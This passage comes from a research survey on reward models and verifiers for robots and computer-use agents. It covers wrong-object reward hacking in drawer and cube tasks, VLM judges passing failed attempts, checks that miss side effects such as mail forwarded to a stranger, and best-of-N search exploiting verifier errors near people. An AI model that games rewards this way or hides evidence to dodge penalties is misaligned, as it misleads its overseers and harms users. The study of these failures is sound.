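Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot did not open the middle drawer far enough and pulled the upper one out more than 20 mm further. The reward came from RoboReward, from the simulator's record of the middle drawer, or from Robometer, a VLM-based reward model that here estimated success from eight frames. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following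 percentage points.

| Source of reward | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer opened, whether or not the task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The increase of 1.6 points is well within the margin of error. The problem also appeared when a physical robot ran the policies trained in simulation. The robot's wrong-object rate was 8.3% with the starting policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. Success rose with both rewards, so a developer who tracked only success would have missed the increase in wrong-object errors.

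Whether this is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition depends on how harmful the mistake is. In the simulated Robometer runs, if other failures carry no penalty, the true return falls only if the penalty for opening the wrong drawer is at least 0.94 times the reward for opening the right one. That penalty may be too high for a drawer, but it is probably too low for a stove knob. Baumli and colleagues checked for a fall in the true reward, which would miss this failure if the true reward counted only successes.

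Robometer's overall accuracy hid the problem too. It scored a randomly chosen success from the starting policy above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely better than chance, when the comparison included only wrong-object failures. These made up only about 17% of all failures, so the overall figure mostly reflected easy-to-reject attempts in which the robot had made little progress.

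Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a standard result about training that penalises drift from the starting policy. In the ideal trained policy, the probability of each attempt is its starting probability multiplied by exp(R/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here R is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A mistake can therefore become more common even if it earns less reward than a success, provided it earns much more than the other failures.

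Suppose the noodle robot must turn off the front burner, and the judge gives each outcome the score shown here.

| Outcome | Score | Before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off the front burner | 0.9 | 20% | 43% | 91% |
| Turns off the back burner instead | 0.7 | 15% | 22% | 9% |
| Turns off neither | 0.2 | 65% | 35% | under 1% |

With a strong penalty, training increases both how often the robot turns off the correct burner and how often it turns off the wrong one. With a weaker penalty, the mistake becomes rare because the judge scores the correct burner higher. But if the judge scored both burners at 0.9, the robot would end up turning off the wrong one in about 43% of attempts, however weak the penalty became.

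The calculation uses only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a target cube and leave a decoy cube alone. They predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three arrangements. Training raised decoy stacking from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. The result is good evidence for their explanation because they made the prediction first.

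One proposed repair redraws the images of each attempt with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, then scores the new images. The robot then earns nothing for opening the upper drawer when the instruction names a different one. In simulation, success rose by 14.1 points. Wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The method needs a way to redraw the scene, which is available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. It also creates a safety problem, because if the robot knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the redrawn images show the glass upright and the reward can't penalise the damage.

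### Progress at every step or one verdict per attempt

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue that VLMs are better at recognising a finished task than at estimating progress. Their method, VLMeg, asks for at most one verdict per attempt and uses a gate to decide whether to ask at all:

1. A video model generates a successful attempt from the robot's starting image.
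2. A smaller model compares each camera frame with the last part of that video. If no frame has a similarity of at least 0.95, the attempt gets no success reward.
3. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 receives the starting image, the most similar camera frame and the final frame of the generated video. It returns a verdict R of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The reward at each step is rₜ = eₜ + 10R, where eₜ is a dense bonus for following the generated video.

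Tests on closing a tap show why the choice of frame matters. The VLM was right 42% of the time without reference images and 100% with them. It recognised every success when the robot's arm was close to its position in the expert video, but only 20% of successes when the arm was far from it. The gate also avoids frames in which the arm hides the object, as it often does at the end of an attempt.

Robots trained with VLMeg did better on all 12 simulated tasks than robots trained with RoboReward, Robometer or two other progress models. This does not show that verdicts are better than progress estimates, because VLMeg also had the advantages of GPT-5.5 and three to five expert videos per task. Only one rival had such videos. Replacing GPT-5.5 with an 8-billion-parameter model made VLMeg much worse on all four tasks tested.

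VLMeg itself also relies on a dense reward. Successes were too rare for efficient learning without it, but without the verdict, robots could earn a high reward by copying the expert's arm movements without moving the object. The results therefore support using a verdict to correct a dense reward more than replacing one with the other.

The gate creates its own loophole because it checks only the most promising frame of the attempt. A robot that puts the bowl on the table and then knocks it off could still receive the full success reward at every step. Checking the last frame instead would catch this, unless the arm blocked the view. A robot that succeeds in a way that doesn't resemble the generated video may get no success reward.

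In simulations by Lee and colleagues, robots learned faster from a model trained to give progress grades than from one trained to give binary verdicts. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' conclusion, but Lee and colleagues' model gave one grade at the end of each attempt, and their robots started with policies already learned from demonstrations. Liu and colleagues started from scratch and compared their method with several models that score progress during the attempt. A graded final score avoids some of the problems of step-by-step rewards and still distinguishes a near miss from no progress, although it also rewards the near miss.

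The results from Liang and colleagues support judging whole attempts. Each of the three best evaluators gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt at a task in at least three quarters of cases, compared with fewer than half by chance. Step-by-step scores were much less reliable when the robot undid its own work. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised only 24% or 36% of such setbacks, depending on how the frames were presented. None of the 27 evaluators, including SOLE-R1, detected setbacks reliably. In one recording, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf. Five of the nine evaluators shown for that recording lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended with higher scores than before the fall.

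## How do computer-use agents get rewarded for tasks they failed?

A verifier for a computer-use agent can often read the setting or file that the agent had to change, but many verifiers look only at screenshots and the agent's log. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *OSReward*. People have written checking programs for only a small number of tasks, and these programs cannot run on old recordings because there is no live computer to inspect.

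### From instruction to reward

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn on automatic replies in their work email account and save the change. The agent opens the mail settings, switches automatic replies on, writes a message, clicks "Save" and reports that it has finished. A VLM judge then compares the final screenshot with the instruction and returns a reward of 1 or 0. If saving leaves the settings page open and a closed menu hides the account name, the final screenshot looks the same in all of these cases:

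| What the agent did | Final screenshot | Work account's stored setting |
|---|---|---|
| Turned replies on and saved | On | On |
| Turned replies on but did not save | On | Off |
| Turned replies on and saved, but in a personal account | On | Off |
| Turned replies on and saved, and also started forwarding all mail to a stranger | On | On |

The judge cannot tell these four attempts apart, so they all earn the same reward. A program that reads the work account's stored setting gives the second and third attempts 0, but it still gives the fourth 1 because automatic replies are on. To catch the forwarding, the program would have to compare the account's other settings with their values before the task.

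Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that even people find some tasks hard to judge from screenshots, because the decisive evidence never appears on screen.

Program-state checks have a different weakness, because most read only the final state. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train agents with such checks in *CUA-GYM* and acknowledge that the checks cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state. The email agent could delete the work account, add it again and turn on automatic replies, and it would still pass the check.

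### How often do judges pass failed attempts?

OSReward, a test set from July 2026, contains 1,019 recorded attempts at tasks on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models made the attempts. Three annotators independently reviewed each attempt, and senior reviewers settled the quarter of cases in which the annotators disagreed. The final labels were 440 successes and 579 failures. A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had guessed it without checking.

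Sun and colleagues then had 27 VLMs judge every attempt using its last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The table gives results for seven of these VLMs.

| Judge | Successes passed | Failures passed | Failures passed in the hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 12.2% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 7.8% | 22.7% |
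| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 18.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.1% | 45.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.5% |

Across all 27 judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. Every judge's most common error was passing a task that the agent had left incomplete. The ratio slightly overstates the bias because the set contains more failures than successes, so even a judge with equal error rates would make 1.3 wrong passes for every wrong rejection. The strongest judges were close to balanced. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, wrongly passed 11.1% of failures and wrongly rejected 8.9% of successes. Weaker judges were far more lenient, and a few, such as GPT-5.2, were too strict.

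The hard subset has 284 attempts, mostly ones that had divided the annotators, and 70% of them are failures. The best judge classified 69.7% of the attempts correctly, no better than a judge that rejects everything. The attempts were chosen to be hard, so these rates are a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use. Such errors may matter more in training, where an agent that learns from a judge's verdicts could produce more failures that look like successes.

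Sun and colleagues argue that judges trust the agent's account more than the screen. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. Changing which screenshots the judge received altered accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness. This shows that judges rely on the text, but much of that reliance is justified, because accuracy fell without it. Removing the reasoning but keeping the list of actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. A more direct test of whether false claims mislead judges would change only the agent's closing message.

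OSReward scores side effects separately from success. An agent that deletes mail it was only supposed to read can still count as successful, but it gets an alignment score of 0. Only one successful attempt did lasting damage of this kind, and the researchers removed its score. The judges therefore had to separate 59 attempts with small or reversed side effects from 380 with none. The best judge on this measure, GPT-5.5, averaged 58.7% across the two groups, compared with 50% for giving every attempt the top score. Lasting damage may be easier to notice, but the data are not enough to test this.

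The more reliable judges also cost more. A modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5. Sun and colleagues therefore trained OS-Shepherd, an open judge with 9 billion parameters, on labels that several strong judges had agreed on. Judging the same run with OS-Shepherd would cost about $68. Training reduced the share of failed attempts that the judge passed from 40.1% to 14.0%, but it also reduced the share of successful attempts that it passed from 98.9% to 86.6%. In the hard subset, the trained judge still passed 42.4% of failed attempts.

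### Inspecting the computer

A verifier with access to the computer can look for the evidence it needs. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built one that works in four steps:

1. It looks through the available applications, folders and databases to learn where evidence might be.
2. It turns the instruction into requirements, such as "automatic replies are on in the work account".
3. It checks each requirement with read-only tools that take screenshots, open files or query databases.
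4. Fixed rules turn its findings into success, failure or an abstention. The agent's own claim cannot confirm a requirement. Confirmation takes at least one reading of stored data, and refutation takes two separate checks.

They compared VeriCUA with two simpler verifiers: a VLM judge that received only the instruction and the final screenshot, and a checking program that a model wrote for each task without first exploring the computer. All three used Gemini 3 Flash, and the benchmarks' official checkers supplied the true labels. Each cell gives the share of successful attempts that the verifier passed, then the share of failed attempts that it passed. VeriCUA's abstentions count as fail verdicts.

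| Environment | VLM judge | Generated check | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 69.7% / 15.4% | 84.8% / 16.9% | 87.9% / 7.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 75.0% / 27.9% | 78.1% / 25.9% | 71.3% / 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 60.0% / 24.8% | 72.5% / 21.7% | 60.0% / 5.4% |

In every setting, generated checks passed more successful attempts than the VLM judge did, but they were hardly better at rejecting failed ones. Reading program state helps only if the script reads the right state, and the generated scripts sometimes read the wrong state. In one AndroidWorld task, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The VLM judge and the generated check both passed the attempt, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

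On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA passed 57.6% of successful attempts when it could inspect only the interface, and 87.9% when it could also inspect files and databases. It passed 3 of 41 failed attempts in both cases. The low false-positive rate therefore seems to come from the rules against passing an attempt without good evidence, and stored data mainly helps to confirm real successes.

The VLM judge in this comparison is weak because it had only one screenshot and no log. On the recorded attempts in OSReward, where no verifier can inspect a live computer, VeriCUA's accuracy was 87.2%, and the same Gemini model scored 87.0% with one call, five screenshots and the log. VeriCUA did better on the hard subset, with 70.4% against 57.0%, but it uses roughly ten times as many calls as a single-call judge, which is a lot of computation for recordings that are mostly easy.

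### What to do with an abstention

VeriCUA gave a verdict on 70–82% of the live attempts, and it was more accurate on those attempts than overall. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Environment | Attempts with a verdict | Accuracy of those verdicts | Abstentions that were really successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 82% | 95.1% | about 4 of 13 |
| OSWorld | 78% | 88.7% | about 42 of 79 |
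| ScienceBoard | 70% | 91.6% | about 13 of 50 |

Counting abstentions as failures is sensible when developers are choosing examples for an agent to imitate, because it keeps doubtful attempts out. But in GRPO, an abstention with a reward of 0 gets the same negative advantage as a proven failure in the same group, even though more than half the abstentions on OSWorld were successes. The training program could exclude these attempts from the group instead, but an agent could then avoid a penalty by leaving too little evidence for a verdict. Developers would therefore need to monitor whether abstentions became more common.

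### Why most rewarded attempts can be failures

A false-positive rate of 15% sounds tolerable, but its effect depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts succeed and the judge has the AndroidWorld rates above. It passes 69.7% of the 10 successes, or about 7, and 15.4% of the 90 failures, or about 14. Of the 21 rewarded attempts, two thirds failed. In general, if b is the agent's true success rate,

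share of rewarded attempts that failed = (1 − b) × FPR / [(1 − b) × FPR + b × TPR]

where FPR is the share of failures passed and TPR is the share of successes passed.

| True success rate | Rewarded attempts that failed, VLM judge | Rewarded attempts that failed, VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 44% |
| 25% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 18% | 8% |

Rewards are therefore least reliable on the tasks that an agent most needs to learn. In the ScienceBoard results, for example, the agent succeeded in 40 of 169 attempts. The VLM judge passed 24 of those successes but also passed 32 failed attempts, so 57% of the attempts it passed were failures.

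The AndroidWorld rate is uncertain. The paper's other figures imply that the judge passed 6 of 41 failures, or 14.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 28%. If the true success rate is 10%, anywhere from about half to four fifths of the rewarded attempts could be failures.

If developers fine-tune an agent on its rewarded attempts, it imitates the rewarded failures along with the successes. In reinforcement learning, the effect depends on which failures the judge passes, so two judges with nearly the same overall error rates can teach different behaviour. Suppose the email agent saves the change in 10 attempts, forgets to save in 14 and fails in other ways in 76. A judge that wrongly passes the 14 unsaved attempts rewards forgetting to save more often than saving, while a judge that wrongly passes 14 of the other failures makes just as many errors but never rewards forgetting to save.

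| Attempt | Number | Pass rate if errors are spread evenly | Pass rate if errors are concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the change | 10 | 70% | 70% |
| Does not save | 14 | 15% | 100% |
| Fails in another way | 76 | 15% | 0% |

Saving earns the most reward on average with the first judge, so training still reinforces it, but with the second judge the agent earns more by not saving. Both judges pass about 14 of the 90 failures, so the overall false-positive rate would not reveal this difference.

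A judge's errors cause problems on very hard tasks even when they are evenly spread, because GRPO strongly reinforces a single false pass in a group. If all eight attempts in a group fail, a judge with a 15.4% false-positive rate has a 74% chance of passing at least one, assuming its errors are independent.

### Separating process from outcome

An agent can do everything right and still fail because a website is down. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give such an attempt two scores. Their Universal Verifier first writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and awards points. The process score is

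points earned / maximum points

over the criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes or no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Suppose the email task gives 2 points for opening the work account, 3 for turning on replies and 5 for saving. If the server goes down before the agent can save and the agent reports this, its process score can be 1.0, although the outcome is a failure. If the agent forgets to save, its process score is 0.5 and the outcome is again a failure. A separate step checks for unrequested side effects. In one case, the user wanted to compare delivery times for a vehicle part, and the agent added the part to the shopping cart. These side effects almost always make the outcome a failure but remove only some of the process points.

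The process score helps developers find out what went wrong, but an agent trained on it alone could earn a high reward without finishing the task. The outcome score matches what the user wants, but it penalises the agent when a broken website stops it from finishing.

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on 140 web attempts labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. They measured agreement on outcomes with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each cell gives the in-house result first, then the outside result. WebVoyager and WebJudge are earlier VLM judges.

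| Verifier and model | Failures passed | Successes rejected | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

Much of the improvement over the original WebVoyager comes from the newer model, but the Universal Verifier also does better when both use the same model. The outside set is the fairer test, because the developers had refined the verifier against the in-house labels. Agreement on the process score was lower (κ of 0.59 and 0.43). People also disagreed more about process than about outcome.

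Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, since κ between annotators on outcomes was 0.53–0.57. But in a separate analysis of the outside set, κ between people and the verifier was only 0.39 before the annotators read the verifier's reasoning, and 0.63 afterwards. The annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 from success to failure. Some of them had clearly missed real errors. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, and the search results showed a cheaper one than it chose. But a persuasive explanation can also lead annotators to change a correct label, so 0.39 is better evidence of independent agreement.

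The Universal Verifier reads every screenshot, which should help it notice an error message that appeared briefly. It still relies on what appeared on screen, so like a simpler judge, it could miss that a setting wasn't saved.

### Successes marked as failures

Program-state checks also sometimes mark successful attempts as failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that the official checkers of five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two VLMs labelled every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

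| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 150 | 16 | 7 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but the checker rejected its answer. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. The total also depends on judgment, since the two groups of reviewers put the error rate at 20.2% and 13.5% on the attempts both reviewed.

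The 15.3% is a share of failure verdicts, so it isn't the false-negative rate. Seven of the errors came from broken tasks, which the agent had not completed either. The other 16, or 10.7% of failure verdicts, were successes that the checkers had marked as failures. If a checker passes 50 of 100 attempts, all correctly, that share implies about 5 missed successes among the other 50, or about 10% of all successes. If it passes only 10, all correctly, it misses about 10 successes, or about half. Dong and colleagues didn't review any attempts that the checkers had passed, so the audit doesn't show whether wrong passes or wrong failures are more common.

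Errors in the official checkers also affect the measured accuracy of judges. In the VeriCUA experiments on OSWorld, the official checker was apparently wrong in roughly 18 of the 28 cases that it marked as failures and VeriCUA passed. VeriCUA's real false-positive rate there may therefore be well below the measured 13.9%, and some of the other verifiers' apparent errors may also be correct verdicts.

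### Do agents learn to exploit the errors?

The studies of judges above all score finished attempts, so none of them tracks a judge's reward and true success together during training.

In the CUA-Gym experiments, Wang and colleagues tracked a separate benchmark score alongside the reward, which came from programs rather than a VLM judge. One AI agent built the starting and completed states for each task. Another wrote the checking program without access to the first agent's scripts, so that the program would test the task and not the first agent's way of doing it. The resulting dataset contains 32,112 tasks. In three training runs, with about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the reward and the score on OSWorld-Verified both rose, and the researchers saw no sign of the two diverging. Training raised one final model's score from 54.5% to 62.1% and the other's from 62.2% to 72.6%.

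This is encouraging evidence for carefully made program checks. But OSWorld-Verified also relies mainly on the final state, so both measures could miss the same side effects or destructive shortcuts. The agent did respond to one unplanned incentive, probably the step limit on each task, by learning to issue several actions in one turn. This shortened attempts by 33–45%. It mostly combined actions in predictable sequences, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format, so the habit seems harmless.

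On VLM judges, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by ZeroGUI's developers in which false-positive rewards made training unstable, which is a different failure from reward hacking. Text-only models and robots have both learned to hack faulty verifiers, so computer-use agents plausibly could too. So far, the errors of computer-use judges are better documented than cases of agents learning to exploit them in training.

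## When does rewarding task progress make a robot less safe?

A robot that serves noodles but leaves the burner lit has completed its task, though not safely. Lu and colleagues measured the rates of task success and safe completion for VLMs that used five camera views to choose a simulated household robot's actions. In the first round, they included only a general reminder to consider hazards in the prompt. In the second, they told the model to list the hazards and then plan around them.

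| Model | Task success, general reminder | Safe completion, general reminder | Task success, hazards listed first | Safe completion, hazards listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 53.8% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 56.3% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5% | 27.3% | 49.1% | 29.8% |

Listing hazards cut GPT-4o's unsafe completions from 47.5% of tasks to 20.0%, but the model did not safely complete more tasks. Gemini's safe completion rate rose by ten percentage points, while its task success rate fell by less than four. When the prompt stated the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o safely completed 67.5% of the tasks. Many tasks could therefore be completed safely, and GPT-4o had often failed to notice the hazard.

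The gap is also large for newer models. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight VLMs, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on steering a robot through simulated city streets. The robot reached its destination in 94.4% of episodes, but did so without collisions, surface hazards or traffic violations in only 0.7%. On the most crowded streets, about 84% of collisions happened while the model was still deciding what to do. Pausing the simulator during those decisions raised safe completion there from 0.7% to only 19.8%.

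These VLMs were not trained on the benchmark tasks, so the results show how far success and safety can differ, but not the effect of rewarding progress. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), better-performing models tended to have fewer unsafe successes. The share of successful episodes that were unsafe was 12.5% for OpenVLA-OFT and 37.5% for ACT.

### Choosing the best of N actions

A reward can change a robot's behaviour without any training. In best-of-N selection, the policy proposes N candidate actions, a verifier scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores.

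Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of this search in text models. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller proxy models on these labels, used them to pick the best of N responses, and scored each winner with the gold model. As N grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, following

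R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection moves the output from the original policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Since d grows slowly with N, from 0.90 at N = 5 to 1.83 at N = 75 and 3.16 at N = 60,000, with a good proxy N can be large before the gold score starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

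Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of labelled comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.53 to 3.55.

Random error alone does not necessarily cause the fall. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality, so more search still helps. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall they observed requires a different kind of error. A verifier might, for example, overrate particular bad options, such as a robot's shortcut past somebody's hand.

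### Sixty robot tasks

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm controlled by the VLA π0.5. They used 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark of tasks such as placing an apple on a plate without touching obstacles or a simulated human hand. They ran each case ten times per setting, with N between 1 and 75.

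At each decision, a physics simulator predicts what every candidate would do over the next five control steps and gives it the score

R = 0.5S + 0.5T

The safety score S is −v/5, where v is the number of predicted violations, with a minimum of −1. The progress score T runs from −1 to 1 and rewards approaching, grasping, lifting and carrying the object, with large bonuses for finishing. The robot carries out the winning candidate and then chooses again.

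Suppose one candidate would finish the task but touch a hand during one of the five steps, giving it T = 1, S = −0.2 and a total of 0.40. A safe candidate that carries the object 4 cm closer to its goal has T = 0.16 and S = 0, for a total of 0.08. The robot therefore touches the hand, even though the verifier predicted the contact and weighted safety and progress equally. In the paper's text, each violation scores −1, which differs from its formula. With that score, the unsafe candidate would total 0 and lose to the safe one.

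Khattar and colleagues then added errors to the verifier's predictions. One version misplaced objects by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 10 cm along each axis. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot's actual environment stayed the same, so they could rescore every chosen action with a perfect verifier, which used the unaltered simulator.

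| Selection | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| N = 75, objects misplaced | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| N = 75, arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| N = 75, arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| N = 75, average of the three faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |

More search did not make the robot less safe overall. With the faulty verifiers, safe completion rose about half as much as with the perfect verifier, but violations fell only about a fifth as much. The faulty verifiers' average gains are small enough that chance may explain them. Even with the perfect verifier, safe completion reached about 50% at N = 5 and hardly rose after that.

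If the policy without selection is the reference, these averages do not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because safe completion rose. Khattar and colleagues instead define it as a growing gap between predicted and true scores, where the predicted score rises without a matching improvement. They found the clearest harm in particular tasks and groups of tasks.

| Task and verifier error | Change in N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
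|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks near people, arm responds too strongly | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm responds too strongly | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can, objects misplaced | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm responds too weakly | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

The robot placed the banana in every episode, even as the violation rate doubled. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and each single-task rate comes from only ten episodes. The decline near people is more convincing because it also appeared with 18 runs per case, where safe completion fell from 77% to 64%. But the average predicted score fell there too, so the proxy did not simply rise while the outcome worsened. That pattern is clearer when the robot placed a frying pan. As N grew from 5 to 75, the predicted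 score rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never finished that task with misplaced objects, but always did so with a perfect verifier.

The simulator also pauses while the verifier scores its candidates, but events in a real kitchen would continue. When Xu and colleagues raised their models' reasoning effort above the default, collisions on crowded streets rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode because the models took longer to decide. A large N could similarly make a robot less safe unless the scoring is very fast.

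### Unsafe choices the verifier accepts or misses

Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways the robot can choose an unsafe action. In an accepted unsafe choice, the verifier predicts the violation, but the action's progress outweighs it, as in the touched-hand example. This is the underweighting problem described earlier, and it can happen even with a perfect verifier. In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier predicts no violation, but one occurs.

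Filtering out every candidate with a predicted violation prevents the robot from choosing an action despite a predicted danger. It cannot prevent unsafe choices when the danger goes undetected, because those candidates receive a perfect safety score of 0. If such a candidate has the highest combined score, it also has the highest progress score among the candidates that look safe, so it is still selected after filtering. A larger safety weight would not rule it out either.

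Suppose 1% of the noodle robot's candidates are fast routes past a child's arm that the verifier wrongly labels safe. The chance of at least one such route being available is 5% with five candidates and 53% with 75. If these routes always have the highest progress scores, the robot takes one whenever one appears.

To measure this, Khattar and colleagues applied the filter to saved decisions from 40 of the cases, using the verifier that misplaced objects. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of the rise may come from which decisions they counted. They left out decisions in which the verifier rated every candidate unsafe, which happened 268 times with five candidates and never with 75. Always finding a candidate that looks safe may itself be dangerous, because a robot that should stop can keep searching until a mistake by the verifier lets it continue.

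Missed unsafe choices also increased with the other two verifier errors, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. These are small shares of all decisions, but an episode can contain 40 decisions.

### Softer selection and different weights

One remedy is to stop always taking the top candidate. Soft selection picks candidate i with probability

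pᵢ = exp(βRᵢ/σ) / Σ exp(βRⱼ/σ)

where σ is the typical spread of the scores. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-N selection. At N = 75, Khattar and colleagues found:

| Verifier error | Safe completion, best-of-N → soft | Episodes with a violation, best-of-N → soft | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects misplaced | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% | 2 |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% | 16 |
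| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% | 8 |

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they come from the best of four β values tested on the same cases. Two of the results exceed the 49.8% that best-of-N achieved with a perfect verifier. Chance could explain this, but the verifier is also perfect only about the next five control steps, so the action that looks best to it can still leave the robot in a bad position later.

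The other remedy is to fit new weights for safety and progress, using the true scores of saved candidates. Both columns of results below use soft selection.

| Verifier error | Fitted weights, safety and progress | Safe completion, old → new weights | Episodes with a violation, old → new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects misplaced | 0 and 8.4 | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 6.8 and 5.4 | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
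| Arm responds too strongly | 5.8 and 12.1 | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

With misplaced objects, the fit gave predicted safety no weight, probably because predicted safety was only weakly related to real violations. Safe completion still rose slightly, but so did violations. For the other two errors, the weights came from only three cases, which may not resemble the rest. New weights did help in the hardest tasks near people when the arm responded too strongly. The robot safely completed 43 of 50 of those episodes, compared with 34 using soft selection and the old weights.

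The study used a simulator with artificial errors as its verifier, so it isolates how search exploits a verifier's mistakes but doesn't measure how often a learned verifier makes them. The wrong-drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues are more direct evidence about VLM progress rewards.

### A penalty or a limit

Training can build the same trade-off into the policy itself. The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward and maximises

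J_r − λJ_c

where J_r is the expected task reward, J_c is the expected safety cost and λ is a fixed penalty chosen by the designers. Constrained optimisation instead sets a limit b on the cost:

maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ b

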